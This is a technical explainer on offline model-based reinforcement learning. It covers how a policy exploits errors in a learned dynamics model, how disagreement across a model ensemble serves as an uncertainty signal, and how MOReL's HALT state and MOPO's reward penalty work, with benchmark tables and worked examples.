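# Disagreement between dynamics models as a halting signal in offline reinforcement learning

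## Learning to act from recorded data with a learned model of the world

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. The program usually learns by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning it must learn only from a fixed record of what some other decision-maker did. Model-based methods use the record to build a simulator and then train the program inside it. The simulator is always wrong in some situations, and training tends to steer the program into them. One remedy is to build several simulators from the same record and distrust them wherever they disagree. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) ends the simulated episode when the simulators disagree. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) continues the episode but lowers the simulated reward, using a closely related measure of uncertainty.

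### The decision problem

The usual formal description is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a simulated walking robot, the state is roughly the position and speed of every joint, the action is a set of torques, and the reward is mostly forward speed. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

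The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

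Most algorithms do not wait for a run to finish before they revise Q. They apply the Bellman update:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the policy picks in the next state. Updating one estimate from another like this is called bootstrapping. Suppose a two-legged robot earns 2 per step while sprinting, so the estimate for sprinting is 200. An action that earns nothing now but leads to a sprint gets the value 0 + 0.99 × 200 = 198. If the 200 is wrong, so is the 198, and the next update carries the error one state further back.

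The target for the last step of an episode depends on why the episode ended. If the robot falls and the episode terminates, there are no future rewards, so the target is r alone. If a time limit truncates the episode, the robot could have continued, so the target keeps the term γQ(s′, a′). *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), a software library for reinforcement learning datasets, keeps separate flags for the two cases because confusing them biases the value estimates. In the example, treating a time limit as a fall would turn 198 into 0.

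### Why the learner cannot correct itself

An offline learner has only a list of recorded transitions (s, a, r, s′). The policy or mixture of policies that produced them is called the behaviour policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medical treatment, where the record holds patients' histories and their physicians' choices, and a half-trained policy cannot be allowed to treat patients. The new policy can improve on the physicians only by acting differently from them. It therefore reaches states and actions that are rare in the record or missing from it, where predictions fitted to the record must still be accurate. This mismatch between the recorded data and what the new policy encounters is called distribution shift.

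Levine and colleagues illustrate the damage with copying, the simplest offline method. The learner sees the best action for every recorded state and copies it with error rate ε. Over an episode of H steps, the best available bound on its mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can take it into unfamiliar states where the error rate no longer holds. If the learner may run its own policy and receive the right actions for the states it reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, H²ε is 1,000 mistakes, or one at every step, while Hε is one mistake in the whole episode.

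An online learner that overrates an action will try it, and the disappointing result enters its data and corrects the estimate. As He (2023) points out in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a model trained offline cannot correct itself through exploration. An overrated action therefore stays overrated throughout training.

### How a policy exploits a model

Model-based methods first train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state, and often the reward, from a state and an action. In the methods discussed here, the model is a neural network that outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, trained to make the recorded next states as probable as possible. The learner then generates rollouts, in which the policy repeatedly picks an action and the model predicts the next state. The learner improves the policy on these simulated transitions as if they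 were real, for instance with Bellman updates, and uses the improved policy for the next batch of rollouts. Yu and colleagues find this approach attractive because the model learns from every recorded transition, even when rewards are rare, and because supervised learning is more stable than bootstrapping.

In the two-legged robot example, some recorded runs start at a walk and stay there, earning 1 per step for a return of 100. Others start at a sprint and earn a return of 200. No recorded run contains a leap from a walk, which in reality ends in a fall and earns nothing. The network still outputs a prediction for the leap, which is that the robot lands in a sprint. We assume that every other prediction in the model is perfect.

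The Bellman update gives the leap a value of 198, against about 100 for walking on, so the improved policy leaps whenever it is walking. The error then spreads to earlier states. Any state one step before the walk is now worth about 0.99 × 198 = 196, so the policy will seek out states from which it can leap. This failure is called model exploitation, and here it means that the policy collects 198 in the model but 0 in the real world, where the behaviour policy it should have improved on collected 100.

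This can happen even if the model is not optimistic on average. Suppose 100 untried actions are all worth 50, and the model's errors in estimating their values are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 20. The best-looking action will appear to be worth about 100, and a maximising policy will choose it.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. They analysed a learner that draws transitions from a fixed distribution, fits the best model it can and plans in that model with no further safeguard. They write J for expected cost, so lower is better. For the resulting policy π̂ and any rival policy π′,

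J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε + ½ [c(π̂) + c(π′)] · H · δ

The term ε is how far π̂ falls short of π′ inside the model, and δ is the average prediction error on the training distribution. H, which earlier meant the episode length, is here a scaling factor equal to the range of possible costs times γ/(1 − γ)², or 9,900 times that range when γ = 0.99. The important factor is c, which for each policy is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data.

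It is reasonable for the bound to depend on c(π′), since no method can be expected to match a policy that spends its time where data are scarce. The dependence on c(π̂) is a problem because π̂ is unknown until planning ends, and planning pulls it towards poorly covered regions where the model underestimates the cost. If the data come from running some base policy, c(π̂) has no upper limit and π̂ can be arbitrarily worse than that base policy. The bound is tight, so a better proof would not remove the problem. More data from the same source would not reliably remove it either, because they reduce only the sampling error. If no model in the chosen class is perfect, some error remains, and c(π̂) multiplies it.

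In Ross and Bagnell's simulated helicopter hovering task, the one-shot learner did well with only one of three data sources in each condition they tried. A variant that kept gathering fresh data with its current policy did well with all three, but an offline learner can't gather new data. However, the negative result applies to planning without safeguards, and the bound suggests a safeguard, which is to keep c(π̂) small by keeping the policy in regions the data cover.

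### Short rollouts from recorded states

A milder safeguard is to use the model for only a few steps at a time. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) built MBPO (model-based policy optimization) on this idea in *When to Trust Your Model*, and MOPO builds on MBPO. MBPO trains an ensemble, which is several dynamics models fitted to the same data from different random starts. It then samples a real state from the data, runs the current policy in the model for k steps from there, picking a random ensemble member for each prediction, and stores the resulting transitions. A standard algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC) uses these transitions to update the policy and its Q estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the model covers short windows around visited states, and the learned value estimate accounts for everything later.

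How long should the branches be? Janner and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's true return and its return under branched rollouts by

2R [ γᵏ⁺¹ d/(1 − γ)² + γᵏ d/(1 − γ) + k m/(1 − γ) ]

where R is the largest reward, d measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and m is the model's error on the states the current policy visits. The first two terms shrink as k grows and the third rises with it, so for a small enough m some k above zero is best. In a cruder version of the bound, which uses only the model's error on the old policy's states, the best k is zero and the model is useless. The argument for using a model at all therefore rests on knowing m. An online learner can estimate m by visiting those states, and an offline learner cannot.

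In experiments, the best schedule for the hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, increased rollout length from 1 step to 15 over training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. Returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated on this task, and across tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return, so there was little sign of model exploitation. But Janner and colleagues designed MBPO for online learning, and it collected fresh data throughout training. In offline learning, short rollouts also cause a separate harm, even when the model is perfect.

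### The D4RL tasks

Researchers test most offline methods on D4RL, a collection of datasets and simulated tasks that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) assembled so that researchers could train on fixed data and still measure the finished policy exactly. Three of its robots appear throughout this literature: the hopper, the two-legged walker2d, and halfcheetah, a flat running figure with a front leg and a back leg. Hopper and walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, but halfcheetah episodes do not.

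The datasets differ in who did the driving:

- *Random* data come from a policy with random initial weights, over a million steps.
- *Medium* data are a million steps from a policy that SAC trained only part of the way.
- *Medium-replay* data, which Yu and colleagues call "mixed", contain everything SAC recorded on its way to the medium level: about 200,000 steps for hopper and 100,000 for each of the other two.
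- *Medium-expert* data join equal amounts of expert and weaker driving, two million steps in all.

A D4RL score is 100 × (return − random return)/(expert return − random return), so a random policy scores 0 and a fully trained SAC policy scores 100. Fu and colleagues name two limits that matter for methods built on uncertainty. The benchmark does not explore randomness in the environment in depth. Researchers also often tune their settings by testing policies in the simulator, which a truly offline user cannot do, so published scores look better than such a user should expect. D4RL was still the default benchmark in November 2026, according to Younis and colleagues, although it depends on unmaintained software. The new locomotion datasets from Younis and colleagues use stronger experts (1.34 times D4RL's return on halfcheetah, 1.49 times on walker2d), so scores on the two collections are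 not comparable.

Yu and colleagues ran plain MBPO on D4RL without new data or a penalty for uncertainty. The table lists its scores beside those of behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions.

| Data | Hopper: MBPO / cloning | Halfcheetah: MBPO / cloning | Walker2d: MBPO / cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 / 1.6 | 30.7 / 2.1 | 8.6 / 9.8 |
| Medium | 4.9 / 29.0 | 28.3 / 36.1 | 12.7 / 6.6 |
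| Medium-replay | 49.8 / 11.8 | 47.3 / 38.4 | 22.2 / 11.3 |
| Medium-expert | 56.0 / 111.9 | 9.7 / 35.8 | 7.6 / 6.4 |

Ross and Bagnell's worst case is not typical. MBPO beat plain SAC, which learns without a model, on eleven of the twelve datasets, and did best relative to cloning on the varied medium-replay data. But it scored below cloning on five datasets. On halfcheetah, it scored 9.7 with a dataset that is half expert data, far below the 47.3 it reached with a twentieth as many steps and no expert data. Scores also varied widely between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 34.5 on hopper's medium-expert data. Low scores alone do not prove model exploitation, but we would expect such erratic failures if success depends on which model errors the policy happens to find.

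### Known and unknown regions

The idea of marking where a model can be trusted predates offline deep learning. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced an algorithm called E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit). According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture Note 9*, E3 divides states into known ones, which the learner has visited often enough, and unknown ones. The learner then plans either to earn reward within the known states or to reach an unknown state and learn about it.

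*R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) pursues both aims with a single plan. Its model initially assumes that every action in every state gives the maximum reward. The version in *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (2011) marks each state-action pair as known or unknown and adds a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward forever. In the model, untested actions lead to this state. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) explains that this works because the best policy in such a model either is nearly optimal in reality or tries unknown state-action pairs and gathers information about them. R-MAX deliberately exploits its model's errors, because acting on an overestimate produces data that improves the model.

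An offline learner cannot collect new data, so it has to use the division between known and unknown to be cautious. Kidambi and colleagues cite E3 and R-MAX as forerunners that make this division but do not use it for pessimism. In their algorithm, MOReL, an unknown action leads to an absorbing state called HALT, which has a low reward instead of the maximal reward that R-MAX assigns. The visit counts that E3 and R-MAX use to decide what is known do not carry over, because a robot with continuous joint angles practically never visits the same state twice.

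## What disagreement between dynamics models measures

When states never repeat, a learner cannot count visits to them, but it can train an ensemble of dynamics models and compare their predictions. Each model starts from different random parameters, and some methods also train each one on a different random resample of the transitions. Training pulls the models towards the same prediction where the data contain many similar transitions. Where there are none, the predictions depend more on the random starting parameters and so tend to spread out. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) states the assumption that models tend to differ on transitions they have little information about and to agree on those they have enough information about.

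Disagreement between dynamics models is used to detect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as gusts of wind, and more data cannot remove it. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an ensemble of Gaussian networks, each member's learned variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between members represents epistemic uncertainty. The distinction matters because if a model simulates the wind correctly, the policy has no error to exploit.

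### The signals

For a given state and action, member i of an ensemble of N models predicts a next state with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and μ̄ is the average of the N means. For a robot, μᵢ, σᵢ and μ̄ are vectors with one entry per state variable, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Researchers have turned such predictions into a single number in several ways. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compares most of them.

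The simplest signals use only the means. The largest pairwise difference is

maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖

Kidambi and colleagues use it in MOReL, which treats an action as unknown when this number exceeds a threshold. The largest deviation from the ensemble mean is

maxᵢ ‖μᵢ − μ̄‖

These two cannot be far apart, because the pairwise difference is always between one and two times the deviation.

The ensemble standard deviation also takes account of the learned variances. Suppose a rollout picks a random member for each prediction and then samples from that member's Gaussian, as in MBPO. By the law of total variance, the variance of each next-state variable is

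(1/N) Σ σᵢ² + (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The first term is the average learned variance and the second is disagreement. The ensemble standard deviation is the square root of the sum.

MOPO's signal, the largest learned variance, ignores the means altogether:

maxᵢ ‖σᵢ‖

The usual name is imprecise. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) writes the formula with standard deviations, as is done here.

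Two further signals compare whole distributions. For the log-likelihood variance, one member generates a next state s′. Every member then computes the logarithm of the probability density it gives to s′, and the signal is the variance of those N numbers:

Varᵢ [ log Pᵢ(s′ | s, a) ]

Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*, use it for robots that see through a camera, with models that predict a compressed representation of the image. The leave-one-out KL divergence picks a member i at random, merges the others into one Gaussian P₋ᵢ, and computes

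KL(Pᵢ ‖ P₋ᵢ)

This measure is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as P₋ᵢ gives less probability to what member i predicts. Lu and colleagues take it from *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2020).

### Three one-dimensional cases

A single state variable, such as the angle of one joint, is enough to show how the signals differ.

In the first case, four models predict means of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.8, each with a learned standard deviation of 0.1. The means average 1.2, and their squared deviations from that average are 0.04, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36. These average 0.125, so the standard deviation of the means is about 0.35.

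In the second case, all four models predict 1.0 with a learned standard deviation of 0.5. They agree that the outcome is noisy.

In the third case, all four predict 1.0 with a learned standard deviation of 0.1, and the true next value is 3.0.

| Signal | Case 1: one model differs | Case 2: agreed noise | Case 3: agreed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest deviation from the mean | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
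| Standard deviation of the means | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Largest learned standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Log-likelihood variance (for s′ = 1.0) | 188 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out KL divergence | 1.0 to 19 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case the largest pairwise difference depends heavily on one model. Without the fourth model it would be 0.2 instead of 0.9. For the same reason, signals that take a maximum tend to grow with the size of the ensemble. If the predictions are normally distributed, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is about 2.1 standard deviations with four models and 2.7 with seven. A threshold chosen for one ensemble size is therefore wrong for another. According to Lu and colleagues, MOReL computes its signal from four models and MOPO from seven. They also found that the ensemble standard deviation changed much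 less as they added models.

The last two rows show that the distribution-based signals can be erratic. The log-likelihood variance is so large because the fourth model's mean is eight standard deviations from s′ = 1.0. Reducing all four learned standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.05 would make the variance 16 times larger without changing how much the models' means disagree. The KL divergence is 19 if the fourth model is randomly chosen and between 1.0 and 1.4 otherwise, so the same action can get a high or low score by chance.

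The second case matters most in random environments, where penalizing learned variance would lower the policy's reward for noise that the model may simulate perfectly. The D4RL robots, however, are deterministic, so the models have no noise to learn. Benechehab and colleagues point out that all of the error in such an environment is epistemic, meaning that it comes from too little data or from a type of model that cannot represent the true dynamics. A large predicted variance there in effect measures how badly the network fits similar transitions, which is how MOPO's signal can carry information about model error.

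In the third case, the models are wrong by 2.0, or 20 times their learned standard deviation, and every disagreement signal is zero. A short identity shows what is missing. If y is the true next value, the members' average squared error is

(1/N) Σ (μᵢ − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

Disagreement is the last term and does not measure the error of the average prediction, (μ̄ − y)². If the true value in the first case is 1.0, disagreement accounts for 0.125 of the average squared error of 0.165. In the third case, it accounts for none of the average squared error of 4.

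### Disagreement, error and distance from the data

Discussions of uncertainty often treat disagreement, model error and distance from the data as the same thing. A learner can compute disagreement from the ensemble alone, and it can compute distance from the data if it has a way to measure how far apart two state-action pairs are. It cannot compute the model's error on an unrecorded action, because that requires the true outcome. A policy exploits model error, and the theory behind both MOReL and MOPO requires a measure of that error, for which disagreement and distance are both substitutes.

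Distance from the data is an imperfect substitute for model error because a model can be accurate far from the data and wrong close to them. A network that has learned how a leg swings may predict the swing correctly at speeds absent from the data. Near the ground, a small change in a foot's height determines whether it lands or keeps moving, and a network that smooths over this difference can be badly wrong between two similar recorded states.

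Lu and colleagues tested the signals against the true error, which they could compute because D4RL's tasks run in a simulator. They used the squared distance between the predicted and the true next state, which suits deterministic dynamics. The Wasserstein distance, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. If both distributions are single points, it is the distance between the points. Total variation distance, also common in the theory, would be less useful here because it equals 1 whenever two deterministic predictions differ even slightly.

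Their first test, "Transfer", measures prediction error on data from other policies. They trained models on one D4RL dataset, such as hopper data collected by a random policy, and evaluated the predictions on the other hopper datasets.

Their second test comes closer to offline training because it uses transitions that model exploitation actually leads to. They trained policies inside the learned model for 500 iterations with no penalty for uncertainty, and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They ran these policies in the model and recorded each signal at every step. Then they loaded each simulated state and action into the real simulator and compared the true next state with the predicted one.

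The table gives the rank correlation between each signal and the true error. A correlation of 1 means the signal ranks the transitions in exactly the same order as the true error, and 0 means the two rankings are uncorrelated.

| Signal | Halfcheetah: other policies' data | Halfcheetah: exploitative rollouts | Hopper: other policies' data | Hopper: exploitative rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
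| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest learned variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out KL divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first three signals perform similarly, with the ensemble standard deviation slightly ahead. Learned variance does almost as well as disagreement, as we would expect if it reflects poor fit in these deterministic tasks. The two distribution-based signals do much worse. Lu and colleagues suggest that likelihoods are too sensitive. They also suggest that these two signals were designed for different settings, the first for models of images with well-behaved dynamics and the second for online learning with much less data.

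On halfcheetah, the rank correlation between the pairwise difference and the error falls from 0.79 to 0.58 when the transitions come from exploitative rollouts. If the signal and the error have a roughly bivariate normal relationship, then for two transitions picked at random, the one with the larger signal also has the larger error about 80% of the time at a correlation of 0.79 and about 70% of the time at 0.58, compared with 50% for guessing. On hopper the correlation barely changes, from 0.77 to 0.75. Two robots are too few to say which result is typical, but the halfcheetah result shows that a signal can correlate well with error on ordinary data and considerably less well on the transitions that matter.

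Nguyen and Wellman studied a very different setting, a game in which two players bargain over how to divide a pool of items. They found that training runs with more disagreement about rewards had larger errors in the payoffs that the learned model predicted. This test is coarser than those of Lu and colleagues because each data point is an average over a whole run, so it does not show whether individual predictions with more disagreement are less accurate.

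### How many alarms are false

A halting rule like MOReL's needs a signal that separates bad predictions from acceptable ones. Lu and colleagues observed that errors in a rollout come in spikes, rather than simply building up as the rollout moves away from the data, and that the rollout can return to valid states afterwards. They therefore also tested how well each signal detects the worst errors in the exploitative rollouts, averaging the results over hopper and halfcheetah.

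For the worst 5% of errors, the pairwise difference has an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.91, so a randomly chosen bad step has a 91% chance of getting a higher signal than a randomly chosen ordinary step. But there are 19 ordinary steps for every bad one, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Average precision takes this into account. It is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds from those that catch few bad steps to those that catch all of them. The pairwise difference has an average precision of 0.40, compared with 0.05 for a signal unrelated to error.

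If 50 of 1,000 simulated steps are bad, a threshold that catches half of them with a precision of 0.40 raises about 63 alarms, of which 25 are correct and 38 are false. It misses the other 25 bad steps. The false alarms outnumber the correct ones even though only 4% of ordinary steps set off an alarm. If false alarms were independent from step to step, they would cut short more than half of the 20-step rollouts that contain no bad steps. A lower threshold would catch more bad steps but also raise more false alarms.

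These figures make the problem look slightly worse than it is. The 5% cut-off is arbitrary, and a step just below it may still have a large error, so ending a rollout there does little harm. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the algorithm responds to it. But no threshold on this signal would stop most of the bad predictions while letting nearly all of the good rollouts continue.

Lu and colleagues repeated the test with distance from the data in place of error, checking whether the signals could detect the 5% of simulated state-action pairs farthest from their nearest neighbour in the dataset. The AUC of the pairwise difference drops to 0.81 and its average precision to 0.28, so the models' predictions sometimes agree even for states and actions far from the dataset.

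One explanation is feature collapse. A neural network converts its input into an internal representation before making a prediction, and it can give nearly the same representation to inputs that are far apart. The last layers then treat an unfamiliar state as a familiar one. If this happens in every member of the ensemble, all the members will make confident predictions.

A prediction far from the data may still be correct. Lu and colleagues suggest that their model-based methods succeed partly because they generate accurate transitions far from the data. A policy can learn from these transitions, which a rule based on distance would exclude. For the two robots tested, disagreement detected model error better than it detected distance from the data, which supports this interpretation. But when disagreement is low far from the data, the learner still cannot tell a good extrapolation from a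 bad one that all the models share.

### Ranking errors and measuring their size

For some purposes, a signal only needs to rank errors roughly correctly. Pan and colleagues sort each batch of simulated transitions by uncertainty and keep a fixed fraction with the lowest values, which only requires the signal to be positively correlated with the error. An uncertainty penalty subtracts a multiple of the signal from the reward, so the signal must also be roughly proportional to the error. If the signal is five times too small everywhere, a penalty weight five times larger will fix it, but no single weight can fix a signal that is five times too small in one place and forty times too small in another.

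Benechehab and colleagues compared ensembles with a single autoregressive model on the four hopper datasets to test whether an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are the right size and whether the ensemble is needed. An autoregressive model predicts the state variables one at a time, using those already predicted as inputs for the next. It can therefore capture physical relations between the variables that the usual Gaussian network misses because it predicts each one independently. A single model has no disagreement to measure, so they used its learned standard deviation as the penalty. For the ensemble, they chose the best of three signals: the largest pairwise difference, the ensemble standard deviation and the largest learned variance.

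Calibration was measured on held-out transitions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If a model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, 10% of true outcomes fall below its 10% quantile, 50% below its median, and so on. The statistic is the largest gap between these expected percentages and the observed ones, so a lower value means better calibration.

| Hopper data | Calibration gap: autoregressive / ensemble | D4RL score: autoregressive / ensemble |
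|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.134 / 0.217 | 31.3 / 32.0 |
| Medium | 0.056 / 0.233 | 67.0 / 14.1 |
| Medium-replay | 0.065 / 0.190 | 70.6 / 29.0 |
| Medium-expert | 0.059 / 0.227 | 64.2 / 32.1 |

The ensemble overestimated its errors, since the true outcomes clustered near the middle of the distributions it predicted. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member's learned variance (the first term in the law of total variance) was already about right, and that treating the ensemble as a mixture counted some of the error again by adding the disagreement (the second term). Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a similar effect in rollouts, where picking a random member at each step makes a simple random walk look much more random than it is.

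Over longer predictions, the comparison was mixed. On random data, the autoregressive model's predictions ten steps ahead explained 50% of the variance in the true states, compared with 94% for the ensemble. On medium-expert data, the figures were 88% and 97%. The autoregressive model was more accurate than the ensemble on the other two datasets. Policies trained with it did as well as or better than the ensemble's, even where its long predictions were worse. The researchers suggest this may be because soft actor-critic learns from one simulated step at a time. The score differences are large on three datasets, but they come from a single robot and three random seeds, and the confidence intervals on medium-replay and medium-expert data are about ±20 points for the autoregressive model. The researchers also picked each policy by its return in the real simulator, which inflates both sets of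 scores. The comparison does show that disagreement is not the only usable signal in a deterministic environment, and that adding it to a good learned variance can make the uncertainty estimate worse. Because the calibration test used held-out transitions from the same dataset, it doesn't show how either model behaves on unfamiliar actions.

More recently, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) found the opposite fault in a dynamics model for training robots offline. The model, from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), uses disagreement between five members to measure epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement here is the standard deviation of the members' mean predictions. Singh examined the released code and trained model on ten 20-second recordings of a four-legged robot. Disagreement ranked errors very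 well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over the first 100 steps of a rollout. It did better than a simple count of steps, which also rises with error and needs no ensemble.

The disagreement greatly understated the size of the errors. If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the disagreement, 68% of them would be smaller than the disagreement. Only 16% were at the first step, and only 4.6% over the first 100 steps. Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step and by 42 over 368 steps to reach 68%. A separate multiplier for each horizon did not fully correct the mismatch, because the largest errors were more frequent than a normal distribution predicts.

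Singh identified several causes in the design. The five members are small output networks on top of one shared network, and each member shares 89% of its parameters with the others. They cannot disagree about anything the shared network has lost or distorted. In Singh's own versions of the model, when members shared a network, the average squared error at one step was 7.6 times what their disagreement implied. When they trained separately, it was 2.6 times, although this comparison used only four test trajectories.

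The released code also feeds the average prediction back to every member at each step, so differences between their predictions cannot build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors smaller than the disagreement rose from 4.6% to 33% at 100 steps.

Learned variance was no help in this model, because its training objective pushed the variance to zero. The code takes a random sample from the predicted Gaussian and penalises its squared distance from the true value y. On average this equals

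(μ − y)² + σ²

which is smallest when σ = 0, whatever the error in μ. Li and colleagues read the low variance as a sign that the environment has little randomness, but the objective would have produced it in any environment.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different quantities. Benechehab and colleagues found that learned variance plus disagreement was too large on familiar data. Singh measured disagreement alone, in members that mostly shared their parameters, and found it too small. Singh did not train any policies, so the effect of the wrong scale on them is unknown, and the problem should be smaller in independently trained ensembles like those in MOReL and MOPO. Still, the results give little reason to treat disagreement as an estimate of error size.

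### When the models agree and are wrong

The members of an ensemble usually share the same data, type of network, training objective and tendency to extrapolate smoothly, and differ only in their random initializations and perhaps their resampled transitions. An error that comes from something they share will appear in all of them.

Suppose the data in the two-legged robot example include leaps from a sprint, all of which land safely, but no leaps from a walk. The data then don't show that landing safely depends on speed. A simple rule such as "a leap ends in a sprint" fits every recorded leap, and networks that start from different random weights may all learn it. If they do, they will agree on the outcome of a leap from a walk because they all make the same error.

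If the networks cannot represent the true dynamics, more data of the same kind can bring them all closer to the same wrong function. Their disagreement then shrinks towards zero while the error remains. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore treat epistemic uncertainty as a guide to model error only "assuming sufficient model capacity".

Errors on which the models agree can do more harm than their average frequency suggests, because training a policy against the disagreement signal selects for the errors it misses. Suppose that 1,000 untried actions look far better in the model than they really are, and that the ensemble disagrees about 950 of them. A halting rule removes those 950. The other 50 still look better than anything in the real environment, so training the policy to maximise its simulated return pushes it towards them. A reward penalty has the same effect, since an overrated action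 on which the models agree incurs no extra penalty.

Even the exploitative rollouts in the test by Lu and colleagues do not fully capture this effect, because they came from policies trained without a penalty. That training rewarded policies for finding model errors, but not for favoring errors on which the models agree. Training against the signal rewards both, but it also keeps the policy more often in regions where the models agree because they are right. Which effect dominates probably depends on how many shared errors the policy can reach.

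Over a long rollout, models can also start to agree because the predicted trajectory drifts back to familiar states that the real system would never have reached. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found this in Dreamer, a family of methods that learn from images and predict future states in a compressed representation of them. They trained Dreamer on four simulated control tasks and measured disagreement among five additional networks that predicted the next compressed state. They then started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states, and ran the same actions in the task's simulator to measure the prediction error.

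In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but quickly fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The simulation seemed to drift towards regions of the representation with plenty of training data, where the networks agreed on what would happen next even though the simulated robot no longer matched the real one. The simulated rewards were also systematically too high, perhaps because the well-covered regions were the ones where the trained policy performed well. When the model received a new image at every step, its reward predictions were accurate.

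A halting rule based on disagreement would have stopped some of these rollouts at the start but few of them later, when the errors were larger. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the pull towards familiar regions is mostly visual, and it concerns models of images. For comparison, they looked at an ensemble that predicts halfcheetah's physical state directly. Its rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, so disagreement would have given a warning. MOReL and MOPO also use models that predict physical state directly on the D4RL robots.

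## MOReL: ending the simulated episode where the models disagree

Kidambi and colleagues prove a theorem about an ideal version of MOReL, whose detector flags every action for which the learner cannot guarantee the model's accuracy. Their working version instead flags an action when the models' disagreement exceeds a threshold.

### The detector and the HALT state

Let P(· | s, a) be the real distribution over next states and P̂(· | s, a) the model's. The unknown state-action detector sorts every pair into one of two classes:

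- *known*, if the learner can guarantee that D(P̂(· | s, a), P(· | s, a)) ≤ α
- *unknown*, otherwise

D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and α is a tolerance fixed in advance. An action counts as unknown if the learner cannot guarantee that the model is right about it, even if the model is right.

The pessimistic MDP is the learned model with one extra state, HALT, and altered transitions and rewards:

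- Next state: HALT with certainty if (s, a) is unknown or if s is already HALT; otherwise a draw from P̂(· | s, a).
- Reward: −κ if s is HALT; otherwise r(s, a).

A simulated episode that enters HALT can never leave, so it collects −κ at every later step. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted value of HALT is −100. In these formulas, the unknown action still earns its own reward, and the penalty starts one step later. Kidambi and colleagues assume that the learner already has the reward function, so only the dynamics can be wrong. The learner can then use any standard planning algorithm to search for the best policy in the pessimistic MDP.

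### How low HALT's value must be

Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, without discounting. A known route gives a reward of 1 per step, for a return of 10. The models predict that a shortcut gives 2 per step, for a return of 20, but their predictions for the action at step 3 differ by more than the threshold. If HALT gives −2 per step, the shortcut's simulated return is 2 for each of the first three steps and −2 for each of the other seven, or 6 − 14 = −8, so the policy takes the known route. If the shortcut would really have returned 20, the policy's return is 10 lower than it could have been.

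A HALT state worth zero would have been enough here, since the shortcut would score 6 and the known route 10. But if every step on either route earns a reward of −1, as in a task that the robot should finish quickly, the known route scores −10. With HALT at zero, the shortcut scores −3, because the penalties stop at HALT. Training would then favor the shortcut, even though it leads into the unknown region.

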